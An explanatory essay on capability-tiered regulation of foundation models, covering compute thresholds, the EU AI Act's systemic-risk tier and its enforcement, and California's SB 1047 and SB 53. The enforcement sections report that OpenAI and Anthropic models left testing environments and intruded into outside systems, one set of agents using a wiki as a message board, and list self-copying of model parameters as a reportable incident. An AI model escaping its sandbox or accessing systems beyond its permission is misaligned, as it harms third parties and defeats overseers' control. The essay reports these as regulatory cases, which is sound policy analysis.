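# Proportionate Regulation of Foundation Models: Capability Tiers, Systemic Risk and Who Takes Part

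## What it means to scale duties to capability

A foundation model is an AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. One language model may power a tutoring app, a customer-service line and a programmer's assistant, and the company that trained it may never deal with the people who use them. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability of its time, so the models that qualify change every few months, while older ones stay in use. Since 2023 several governments have written rules for foundation models, and most have chosen a similar design, with few special duties for most models and heavier ones (safety testing, published risk assessments, incident reports, protection against theft) for the most capable.

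The design rests on the legal principle of proportionality, which holds that a burden should be no heavier than its aim requires. The principle is much older than AI, and the Treaty on European Union applies it to the EU's own legislation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, calls for obligations commensurate with risk, so that organisations can afford to comply and the rules do not curb innovation. Strictly, proportionality only guards against excessive burdens, but in AI policy people also use the word to mean that the largest risks should attract duties heavy enough to matter.

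To scale duties to capability, a legislature needs a trigger, a measurable fact that brings the heavier duties into force. The trigger is usually a threshold, a fixed value of some quantity above which those duties apply. Because most risks vary continuously, any threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

Critics of the current thresholds make three claims that are easy to confuse. If training compute is a poor measure of capability, regulators can test models instead of counting operations. If capability is a poor measure of risk, better tests will not help much, and the threshold must also account for how people obtain and use the model. If developers alone cannot manage the risk, no threshold will be enough, because a threshold only determines which developers have duties.

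### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, ten thousand such chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, and real training runs are slower.

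For language models there is a shortcut:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on, often a little shorter than a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

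Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, after training its 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula puts its training compute at 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well under half the 10^26 that American legislators prefer.

DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and the formula should use the smaller number. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the result is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of 10^26. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold. In DeepSeek's own benchmark results, V3 matched or beat Llama on most tests with less than a tenth of the compute, an early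 sign that the link between compute and capability was weakening.

There is also a dispute about which training to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large run that produces the base model. They reason that the known statistical laws describe pre-training, that later fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent, and that recounting after every adjustment would be too burdensome. Legislators in the EU and New York chose to count later training as well. They are right about its importance, because the 1 per cent figure dates from 2024, before developers put much more of their effort into reinforcement learning. The worry about recounting still holds for the thousands of small firms that adapt other people's models.

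### Four things a tier could rest on

*Drawing Lines* (Bommasani, 2023), an essay from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, groups the possible bases for tiers into four categories: the developer, the resources spent on the model, the model's evaluated abilities, and its impact on society.

Regulators can assess properties of the developer, such as head count or revenue, before any model exists. American workplace-safety rules use head count to excuse firms of ten or fewer employees from keeping some injury records. Bommasani rejected this basis for regulating models outright. OpenAI and Anthropic were small companies by the usual measures when their models were already among the most influential in the world, while a large manufacturer trying out a narrow model would face the heavy rules for no good reason. This objection applies to company size as the only test. New York's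 legislators have since given revenue a more limited role, as a second test after compute, which spares smaller developers the heaviest duties.

Resources are the data, money, energy and compute used to develop a model. A developer can estimate them before training starts because someone has to approve the budget.

Evaluated abilities are a model's results on tests, for instance of how well it finds software vulnerabilities. They are available once the model is trained, which can be before its release. The closest parallel is the American limit on lead in children's products, which a laboratory can check before a toy reaches a shop. Bommasani, who helped design HELM, a widely used benchmark for language models, judged in 2023 that evaluations were promising but not ready to determine a developer's duties. Two years later, Bommasani and colleagues still thought it unsettled which risk evaluations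 deserve trust.

Impact is the number of people, businesses or applications that depend on the model, and nobody can observe it until the model has been on the market for a while. Bommasani still preferred it, because impact is the reason for scrutinising a model. He cited as precedent the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Impact is hard to measure because most people use foundation models through other companies' products. A regulator would have to count the applications built on a model, or add up their users and treat a language learner on Duolingo as equal to a banker at Morgan Stanley. With openly released models, even the developer may not know who the users are. As a remedy, Bommasani proposed that companies registering high-risk AI systems in the EU's public database declare which foundation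 models they had built on.

The metrics closest to harm become available last, which limits what a law can require. A regulator who learns from user numbers that a model belongs in the upper tier can no longer require anything about how the developer chose its training data.

### Why regulators began with compute

The main reason to tie scrutiny to compute rather than to particular abilities is that compute gives warning in advance. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that tying scrutiny to abilities would be more direct. But developers often discover what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, and by then someone may already have stolen a copy.

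Compute is also a practical measure. Heim and Koessler note that a cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data, and that a developer who uses less compute to stay under a threshold will get a weaker model if its methods stay the same. Training costs also rise with compute. They estimate that, at 2024 rental prices, the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, so a high threshold exempts most university groups and start-ups.

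President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 followed the same reasoning. The order (Federal Register, 2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" mainly by what it can do, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or enabling powerful cyberattacks. Nobody could apply that definition to a model still in training, so the order told the Secretary of Commerce to work out technical conditions for reporting. Until then, the Secretary was to use training compute as a stand-in for ability and require reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

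Bommasani argues against relying on compute alone, first because compute measures spending, not how a developer distributes a model or what people do with it. Second, no single threshold suits every kind of model. Image generators need far less compute than language models, so a threshold set for the leading language models would miss them. A threshold low enough to include Stable Diffusion, an image generator with a record of pornographic misuse, would also include a great many language models.

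The two camps' practical recommendations are closer than they sound. Heim and Koessler want to use compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and to base safeguards on evaluations and risk assessments. The California report takes much the same view. The remaining dispute is whether a model below the compute threshold should escape scrutiny when there are other reasons to worry about it.

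### From capability to harm

Heim and Koessler relate compute to risk in three steps. More compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error in predicting data), lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to go with greater risk. Each relationship is imprecise, and the imprecision accumulates. If, for illustration, each step had a correlation of 0.8 and compute were related to risk only through these steps, compute would correlate with risk at about 0.5.

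The last link is weak because capability is only one of the things that make a model dangerous. The model's tendencies also matter. A model that could write an effective computer virus but reliably refuses may do less harm than a weaker one that complies, and a model that pursues aims its developer never intended is hazardous even when its users mean well. Access matters too. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes research in which people cheaply removed a model's safety training while keeping most of its abilities. This is easier to do, and harder for the original developer to notice, once the weights (the trained parameters) are public. Risk also depends on reach, since an error repeated to a hundred million people can do more harm than the same error in a laboratory. Finally, it depends on how well society is defended, including how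 quickly software firms fix vulnerabilities and how competent public institutions are. Defenders can use the same skill that finds flaws for attackers to find and repair them.

Greater capability can also reduce some dangers, because a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes. Heim and Koessler think nobody has the data to tell whether this benefit outweighs the harm from people relying on the model more heavily. Williams and colleagues still consider capability a sensible basis for tiers, because it directs duties to the developers whose models pose the most significant risks. They add that a less advanced model could also become unacceptably risky if somebody improved it enough after release.

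### Systemic risk, from banks to models

The term "systemic risk" comes from banking. A failing bank owes money to other banks, which may then be unable to pay their own creditors. It also sells assets quickly, which lowers the price of similar assets held by others, and depositors at sound banks panic and withdraw their savings. The total loss can be many times the first bank's own. After the 2008 crisis, the US Congress put large banks under closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. It set the threshold at $50 billion in assets in 2010 and raised it to $250 billion in 2018, which shows that such thresholds can change.

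Banking has two problems that bankers' good intentions do not solve. A bank's owners bear only part of the damage its failure would do, so they tend to take more risk than is good for everyone else. That is a reason to place heavier duties on the bank. No bank can see the whole network of debts it belongs to, which is also a reason for somebody outside the bank to keep watch.

In its plain sense, systemic risk from AI is a risk of harm that spreads across a whole market or society. If thousands of employers screen applicants with tools built on one model, a flaw in that model affects all of those tools, and an applicant rejected by one employer may well be rejected by the rest. This risk comes from shared dependence, and a fairly ordinary model could produce it. European laws use the term differently. The Digital Services Act applies it to platforms with very many users, while the AI Act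 uses it only for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

### The compute lines as they stand

Executive Order 14110 was revoked by a further order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Executive Order 14409, a 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity, instead calls for classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision, and developers take part voluntarily.

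The states kept compute as the measure of a frontier model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. In March, New York's governor signed amendments that brought the state's RAISE Act close to California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, sets the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and for a large developer at more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's law uses the same two figures. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes as modelled on the other two.

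South Korea's threshold for "high-performance AI" is harder to establish, but the evidence favours a cumulative 10^26. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) traces that figure to the science ministry's notice for the enforcement decree. However, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, from the tracker Digital Policy Alert, says the signed decree omits the draft's safety provisions. That is hard to reconcile with *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025), which reported a month earlier that the ministry would finalise the draft largely unchanged and suspend fines for a time. It also conflicts with *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), which listed safety obligations for high-performance AI among the law's three subjects on the day enforcement began. Meeting the threshold is probably not sufficient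 by itself, since ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act* gives a definition with a second condition, that the system's operation may pose systemic risk.

Llama 3.1 405B crosses only the EU's line in the table below, and DeepSeek-V3 crosses none.

| Law | Compute trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations (10^23 for mainly biological sequence data) | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
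| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | In force; duties on these models since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations, later training included | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, cumulative | In force since 22 January 2026; initial suspension of fines |

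## The EU AI Act's two tiers for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in the upper tier, but its developer can argue that it does not. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also place a model below that threshold in the upper tier. Classification ultimately depends on the legal definition of systemic risk, and scholars and the Commission disagree about what that definition requires.

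### From risky uses to powerful models

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it meant to regulate uses of AI. The draft banned a few uses, set strict rules for "high-risk" ones and imposed few requirements on the rest. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the political deal of December 2023, the Commission expected no more than 5 to 15 per cent of applications to count as high-risk. The company that trained an underlying model had few duties beyond cooperating with the firms that built products on that model.

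That scheme suited models made for one task but fitted badly with models that could power thousands of products. The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council, changed their position on such models more than once. Under Slovenia's presidency, the text left general-purpose AI out. France's presidency then wrote a new title for it. In December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council adopted a position that applied some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems. A developer could still avoid those rules by prohibiting high-risk uses in its terms of service.

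The European Parliament moved more slowly, so it had time to react. In June 2023 it voted to require every developer of a foundation model to involve independent experts and work to reduce the model's foreseeable harms to health, safety, rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The duties were the same for all developers, except for some extra transparency requirements for generative models. The idea of tiers gained support in the talks that followed between Parliament, Council and Commission. Google circulated an unofficial position paper (a "non-paper"), and researchers at Stanford and The Future Society, a non-profit, made their own proposals.

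The negotiators discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP and settled on 10^25. They followed the general structure of the Digital Services Act, which places basic duties on all providers and heavier ones on the largest. The right to contest a classification resembles one in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant platforms. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* suggests that the negotiators included this right because so little was known about risks specific to highly capable models.

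### How a model enters the upper tier

The upper tier consists of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and two definitions determine what that means. Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced models. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by three conditions:

- The risk must be specific to those high-impact capabilities.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
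- It must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the sequence of parties between a model and its effects, from the developer through the firms that adapt and host the model to the final user.

Under Article 51(1), a model enters the systemic-risk tier if it has high-impact capabilities, as judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act left the choice of tools to later legislation, so classification depends mostly on Article 51(2), which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

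The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies these rules. It published them in July, two weeks before the duties began. The guidelines are not legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Suppose a company plans to train a model using 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It must estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts, when it is reserving the computers anyway. Because the estimate is above the threshold, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks, give the figure to two significant digits and explain how it calculated it. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent, so a model estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could actually be just over the threshold. A company whose estimate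 is below the threshold must keep tracking the model's compute for as long as it develops the model.

The count includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even samples the developer discards. It excludes evaluations and failed experiments. In distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a large one, it also excludes the compute used to train the large one. A distilled model can therefore be much more capable than one would expect from its count. If one company makes both models, the Commission may treat them as a single model, because it regards everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. It cannot do so on this basis if a second company does the distilling.

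When the company notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question and how far the model exceeds the threshold. The upper tier's duties apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the company leaves the upper tier on the day it learns of the decision, but it must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

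The second route, designation, requires no particular amount of compute. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, and it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. These are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, results on benchmarks, reach in the EU market, and the number of registered end-users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Impact, which Bommasani preferred as the basis for tiers, therefore has a secondary place in the law. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, such as DeepSeek-V3, if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons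 that have arisen since the decision.

### Whether high capability is enough

Under Article 51(1), a model belongs to the upper tier if it meets "any" of the listed conditions, one of which is having high-impact capabilities. The Commission reads this literally, so a model enters the tier as soon as it has such capabilities. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, read the provision in light of the Act's purpose and conclude that a model must both have high-impact capabilities and present systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, they argue, one of the most advanced models would be in the tier even if near-perfect guardrails kept it from posing any such risk.

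Article 52(2) gives Hacker and colleagues some support. It lets a provider show that a model over the threshold "does not present, due to its specific characteristics, systemic risks", which would make little sense if capability alone determined systemic risk. The Commission concedes that such models may exist, but treats them as exceptions that the provider must prove. It rejects the example Hacker and colleagues use, a model with good safeguards, because it considers that such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating.

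The Commission has the better argument on guardrails. Safety training is easy to remove from a model with public weights, and a developer should not escape the duty to test its safeguards by asserting that they work. The rest of the dispute is mainly about the burden of proof. If systemic risk is a separate condition, the Commission would presumably have to establish it before imposing the duties; otherwise, the provider has to disprove it while already bound by them.

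The words "specific to" are harder to interpret, and Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings. On the first, the words refer to categories of risk, such as cyberattacks or disinformation. Almost nothing then qualifies, because older and weaker models pose risks in the same categories. On the second, they refer to the level of risk, so a risk qualifies when it is markedly greater in the most advanced models. Help with biological weapons would count if frontier models gave an attacker much more of it than older ones. On the third, a risk need only arise from abilities that advanced models have, including ordinary ones such as writing text, so large-scale discrimination and false information could also count.

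Hacker and colleagues would like the law to be that open, but they conclude that the second reading prevails. It fits both the Act's general definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity and the guidelines, which define high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models. Oddly, this means that a severe risk is not systemic under the Act if it is about as severe in old models as in new ones. Hiring tools that share one mediocre model could spread its flaws through a whole labour market without creating a systemic risk as the Act defines it.

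The same wording may also weaken the Commission's power to designate models. Article 51(1) allows it to designate a model for its impact, but Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. A widely used model with modest capabilities seems to meet the first condition but not the second, and its provider would have good reason to argue this in court.

Hacker and colleagues raise another objection, the "moving target problem". As better models appear, an older one is no longer among the most advanced and could drop out of the tier, even though people use it as before and its risks have not changed. The Commission agrees that the level of capability that counts as high-impact is not fixed. For now, the fixed compute threshold limits the effect, since an older model above 10^25 FLOP stays in the tier unless the Commission accepts its provider's arguments against including it.

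They propose separating two questions that the Act treats as one: what makes a risk systemic, and which developers should carry the extra duties. Legislators could define systemic risk without mentioning capability and then limit the duties by compute, benchmark results, release date or company size. In doing so, legislators would have to admit that the limit is there to spare small firms and concentrate enforcement, and that models below it can also be dangerous. The definition would then no longer exclude risks that come from wide use, though this change alone would not bring more models under supervision.

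### The duties in each tier

The lower tier is mostly about disclosure. Providers in the upper tier must also look for dangers and reduce them.

| Subject | All general-purpose models (Articles 53 and 54) | Added in the upper tier (Articles 52 and 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Information for regulators | Technical documentation, available on request | Notification within two weeks; reports of serious incidents |
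| Information for others | Documentation for firms that build on the model; public summary of training content | None |
| Copyright | A policy for complying with EU copyright law | None |
| Risk | None | Model evaluations, including adversarial testing; assessment and mitigation of systemic risks |
| Security | None | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure |
| Representation | An authorised representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere | None |

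Many providers follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Providers of upper-tier models must assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's life, which the Commission considers to begin with the large pre-training run. They must also report incidents such as serious cybersecurity breaches, theft of the model's parameters, and cases where a model copies its own parameters out of the company's control.

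Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to produce the technical documentation or appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about its data. The Commission does not count a licence as open-source if it forbids commercial use or, like the licences for Meta's Llama models, requires special permission above a certain number of users. The exemption does not apply to models in the upper tier, because an open licence does not reduce systemic risk.

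### The lower line, modified models and models kept in-house

The Act describes a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, but gives no test for it. The indicator in the Commission's guidelines is training compute above 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text. The Commission chose this figure as typical of a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter and token, a billion-parameter model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. A model with 8 billion parameters would need only about 2 trillion. Many of the smallest language models therefore fall below the threshold.

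The Commission allows exceptions to this indicator in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech or only forecasts the weather is not general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP. A model below the threshold can qualify if it is unusually versatile.

Thousands of firms adapt models that others trained, so the Commission treats a firm as the provider of a new model only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model was in the upper tier, the modified model is presumed to be in it too, and the firm that modified it takes on the duties in Article 55.

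A third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A modification using that much compute would by itself exceed the EU's upper threshold, and would cost about $9 million at the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used. A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute must instead use a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for an upper-tier model. Someone who knows less about the original model may therefore face a stricter test. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently large enough for the rule to apply, and calls the rule forward-looking.

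The relative measure makes sense because training on the same extra data takes more compute on a larger model. But the size of a change is a poor guide to its danger, since removing a model's safety training takes a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission justifies placing obligations on those who make large modifications by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee what they will do. This implies that providers should foresee small modifications and plan for them, which is a lot to ask when anyone can download the model.

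The Act normally applies once a company places a model on the EU market, whether through an app, a programming interface or a download. The Commission also counts a model as on the market if the company uses it only internally, in processes that are essential to a product or service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The Act would therefore cover a lender that assessed applicants in the EU with its own general-purpose model. It is less clear whether the Act covers a laboratory that uses an unreleased model only for research, because Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

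### Whether to raise the upper line

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission can do this without a new AI Act by adopting a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

The pressure to change the 10^25 FLOP threshold comes from the growing number of models above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that about 30 publicly available models were above it in April 2025, two of them above 10^26. It forecasts that between 103 and 306 models (90 per cent interval) will have passed 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165.

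They expected the total compute available for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assigned 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30 per cent in the two years after that. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models ten times larger received, as a group, roughly ten times as much compute. Because each larger model also needs ten times as much compute, every tenfold band of model size holds a similar number of models. As the largest training runs grow, more bands fit between a fixed threshold and the frontier, so each year adds more models above the threshold than the last.

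Raising the threshold to 10^26 would help only temporarily. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 81 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. That is about half their forecast for 10^25, but well over twice the number of models above 10^25 in April 2025. They also examined a relative threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast for this threshold stays at 14 to 16 new models a year. A relative threshold would keep the regulator's workload steady, but a developer could not be sure whether its model was covered without knowing how much compute its rivals had used.

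The number of regulated models may be lower or higher than the forecast. Some of the models will be available only outside the EU, and the Commission counts all the versions that a provider derives from one large pre-training run as a single model, which should reduce the total further. But the database behind the forecast leaves out less notable models, and some modifiers will become providers themselves. Kumar and Manning also thought that models on the market before August 2025 might be exempt. The guidelines, published after their paper, give the providers of those models until August 2027 to comply, so their release date will make little difference by 2028.

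*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to cross the compute threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from earlier that year, which listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. The European Commission's fact page, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, describes the threshold as "currently under review".

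Those who would raise the threshold can appeal to the Act's own definition of high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models. A presumption that fits the most advanced models of 2023 becomes wrong for more models every year, and each wrong presumption creates paperwork for a company and work for the Commission. The burden also shifts towards smaller firms as chips improve and 10^25 FLOP gets cheaper. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made this point in late November 2026 about a proposed American threshold at the same level. He warned that the costs could give well-funded laboratories an advantage over smaller developers. He put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, though developers seldom publish such figures.

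One argument for keeping the threshold is that a given amount of compute produces more capability every year. DeepSeek-V3 was an early example, and *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* had predicted that a compute threshold would decay in this way. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 may be far behind the frontier and still more capable, and in some respects more dangerous, than anything the negotiators had in mind in 2023. It is also easier to correct the error of including a model than the error of missing one. A company whose model is wrongly above the threshold knows it and can contest the presumption, but the Commission has to notice a dangerous model below the threshold, gather evidence and designate it.

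The two sides disagree about what the systemic-risk tier is for. If it is meant to supervise the most advanced models, the compute threshold should rise as those models advance, but if it is meant to supervise any model that can do serious harm, growing efficiency is a reason to keep the threshold where it is or even lower it. The Act supports both aims, since Article 3(64) refers to the most advanced models and Article 51(3) mentions better algorithms as a reason to adjust the thresholds. A higher threshold would be easier to defend if benchmarks were in place to identify capable models below it. The Commission is therefore working in the wrong order by reviewing the compute threshold while putting off the systemic-risk criteria.

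### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information and documents (Article 91), test a model or have independent experts test it (Article 92), and order a provider to reduce risks, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it (Article 93). It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). The 3 per cent limit is the higher one for providers with turnover above €500 million.

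A provider can face a fine for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Before ordering measures, the Commission will usually hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make any commitments the provider offers binding. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out the details of the procedure, including the selection of outside experts and the provider's right to see the file (reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Commission can also specify how fast access to the model must be, so that a provider cannot obstruct an evaluation with a slow connection.

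The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, had 36 people in its evaluation unit when its enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A unit of that size cannot test a hundred models in depth, so the number of models above 10^25 matters in practice. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office prefers to start with informal technical talks with providers and keeps its formal powers in reserve. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced reporting channels for whistleblowers and for firms that build on other companies' models, which may alert the Office to problems its own staff would not have found.

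The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers in the upper tier received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 providers received requests. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency. Most requests went to firms that had not already been in informal contact with the Office. In September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

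By then both companies had disclosed incidents in which their models left a testing environment and entered outside organisations' systems. At a press briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". His remarks did not open a procedure, but according to Cornelißen, the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls publicly in connection with particular incidents.

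In October the Commission went further. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the intrusions. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

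The incidents happened during testing, and it is uncertain how far the Act applies at that stage. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes the Commission's position that the duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He said the AI Act is product legislation built around placing something on the market, and a model that does damage in a test may not have reached that point. The Commission's argument is reasonable for a model that the company later releases, because the guidelines treat everything from pre-training onwards as the life of one model. It is weaker for a model that the company never puts on the market, because there is then nothing to withdraw from the market and the exclusion for research and prototyping counts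 against applying the duties.

Reporting has been patchy as well. OpenAI reported one incident, in which its agents used a wiki in Graz as a message board. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, although Article 55 requires reports without undue delay. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and according to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged the omission. The duty to report already applied in May, but the Commission could not impose fines until August.

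Even where the Act clearly applies, a recall may come too late to matter. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can reply that it has shut the model down and now uses a different one. He would like regulators to specify in advance what they can demand after an incident, such as requiring a company to cut off a model's internet access until it has fixed the problem.

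## California's SB 53 and the incident it did not cover

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, are both based in San Francisco. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, had been in force since January 2026, but state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the best known of these break-ins. SB 53 scales duties by training compute and revenue, and it limits which incidents must be reported, mostly by the harm they have caused.

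### SB 1047 and its veto

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt. His first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and versions fine-tuned from such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

The cost threshold was the harder of the two to reach. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, a training run would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million. The number of operations needed would have risen as computing got cheaper, and a developer that kept each run below $100 million would have stayed exempt however capable its models became.

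Developers above both thresholds would have had to assess whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, keep a way of shutting them down, and hire outside auditors every year, according to Mission Local. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and faced fines of up to 10 per cent of the cost of compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a $100 million training run, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and then $30 million.

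Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", he wrote. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

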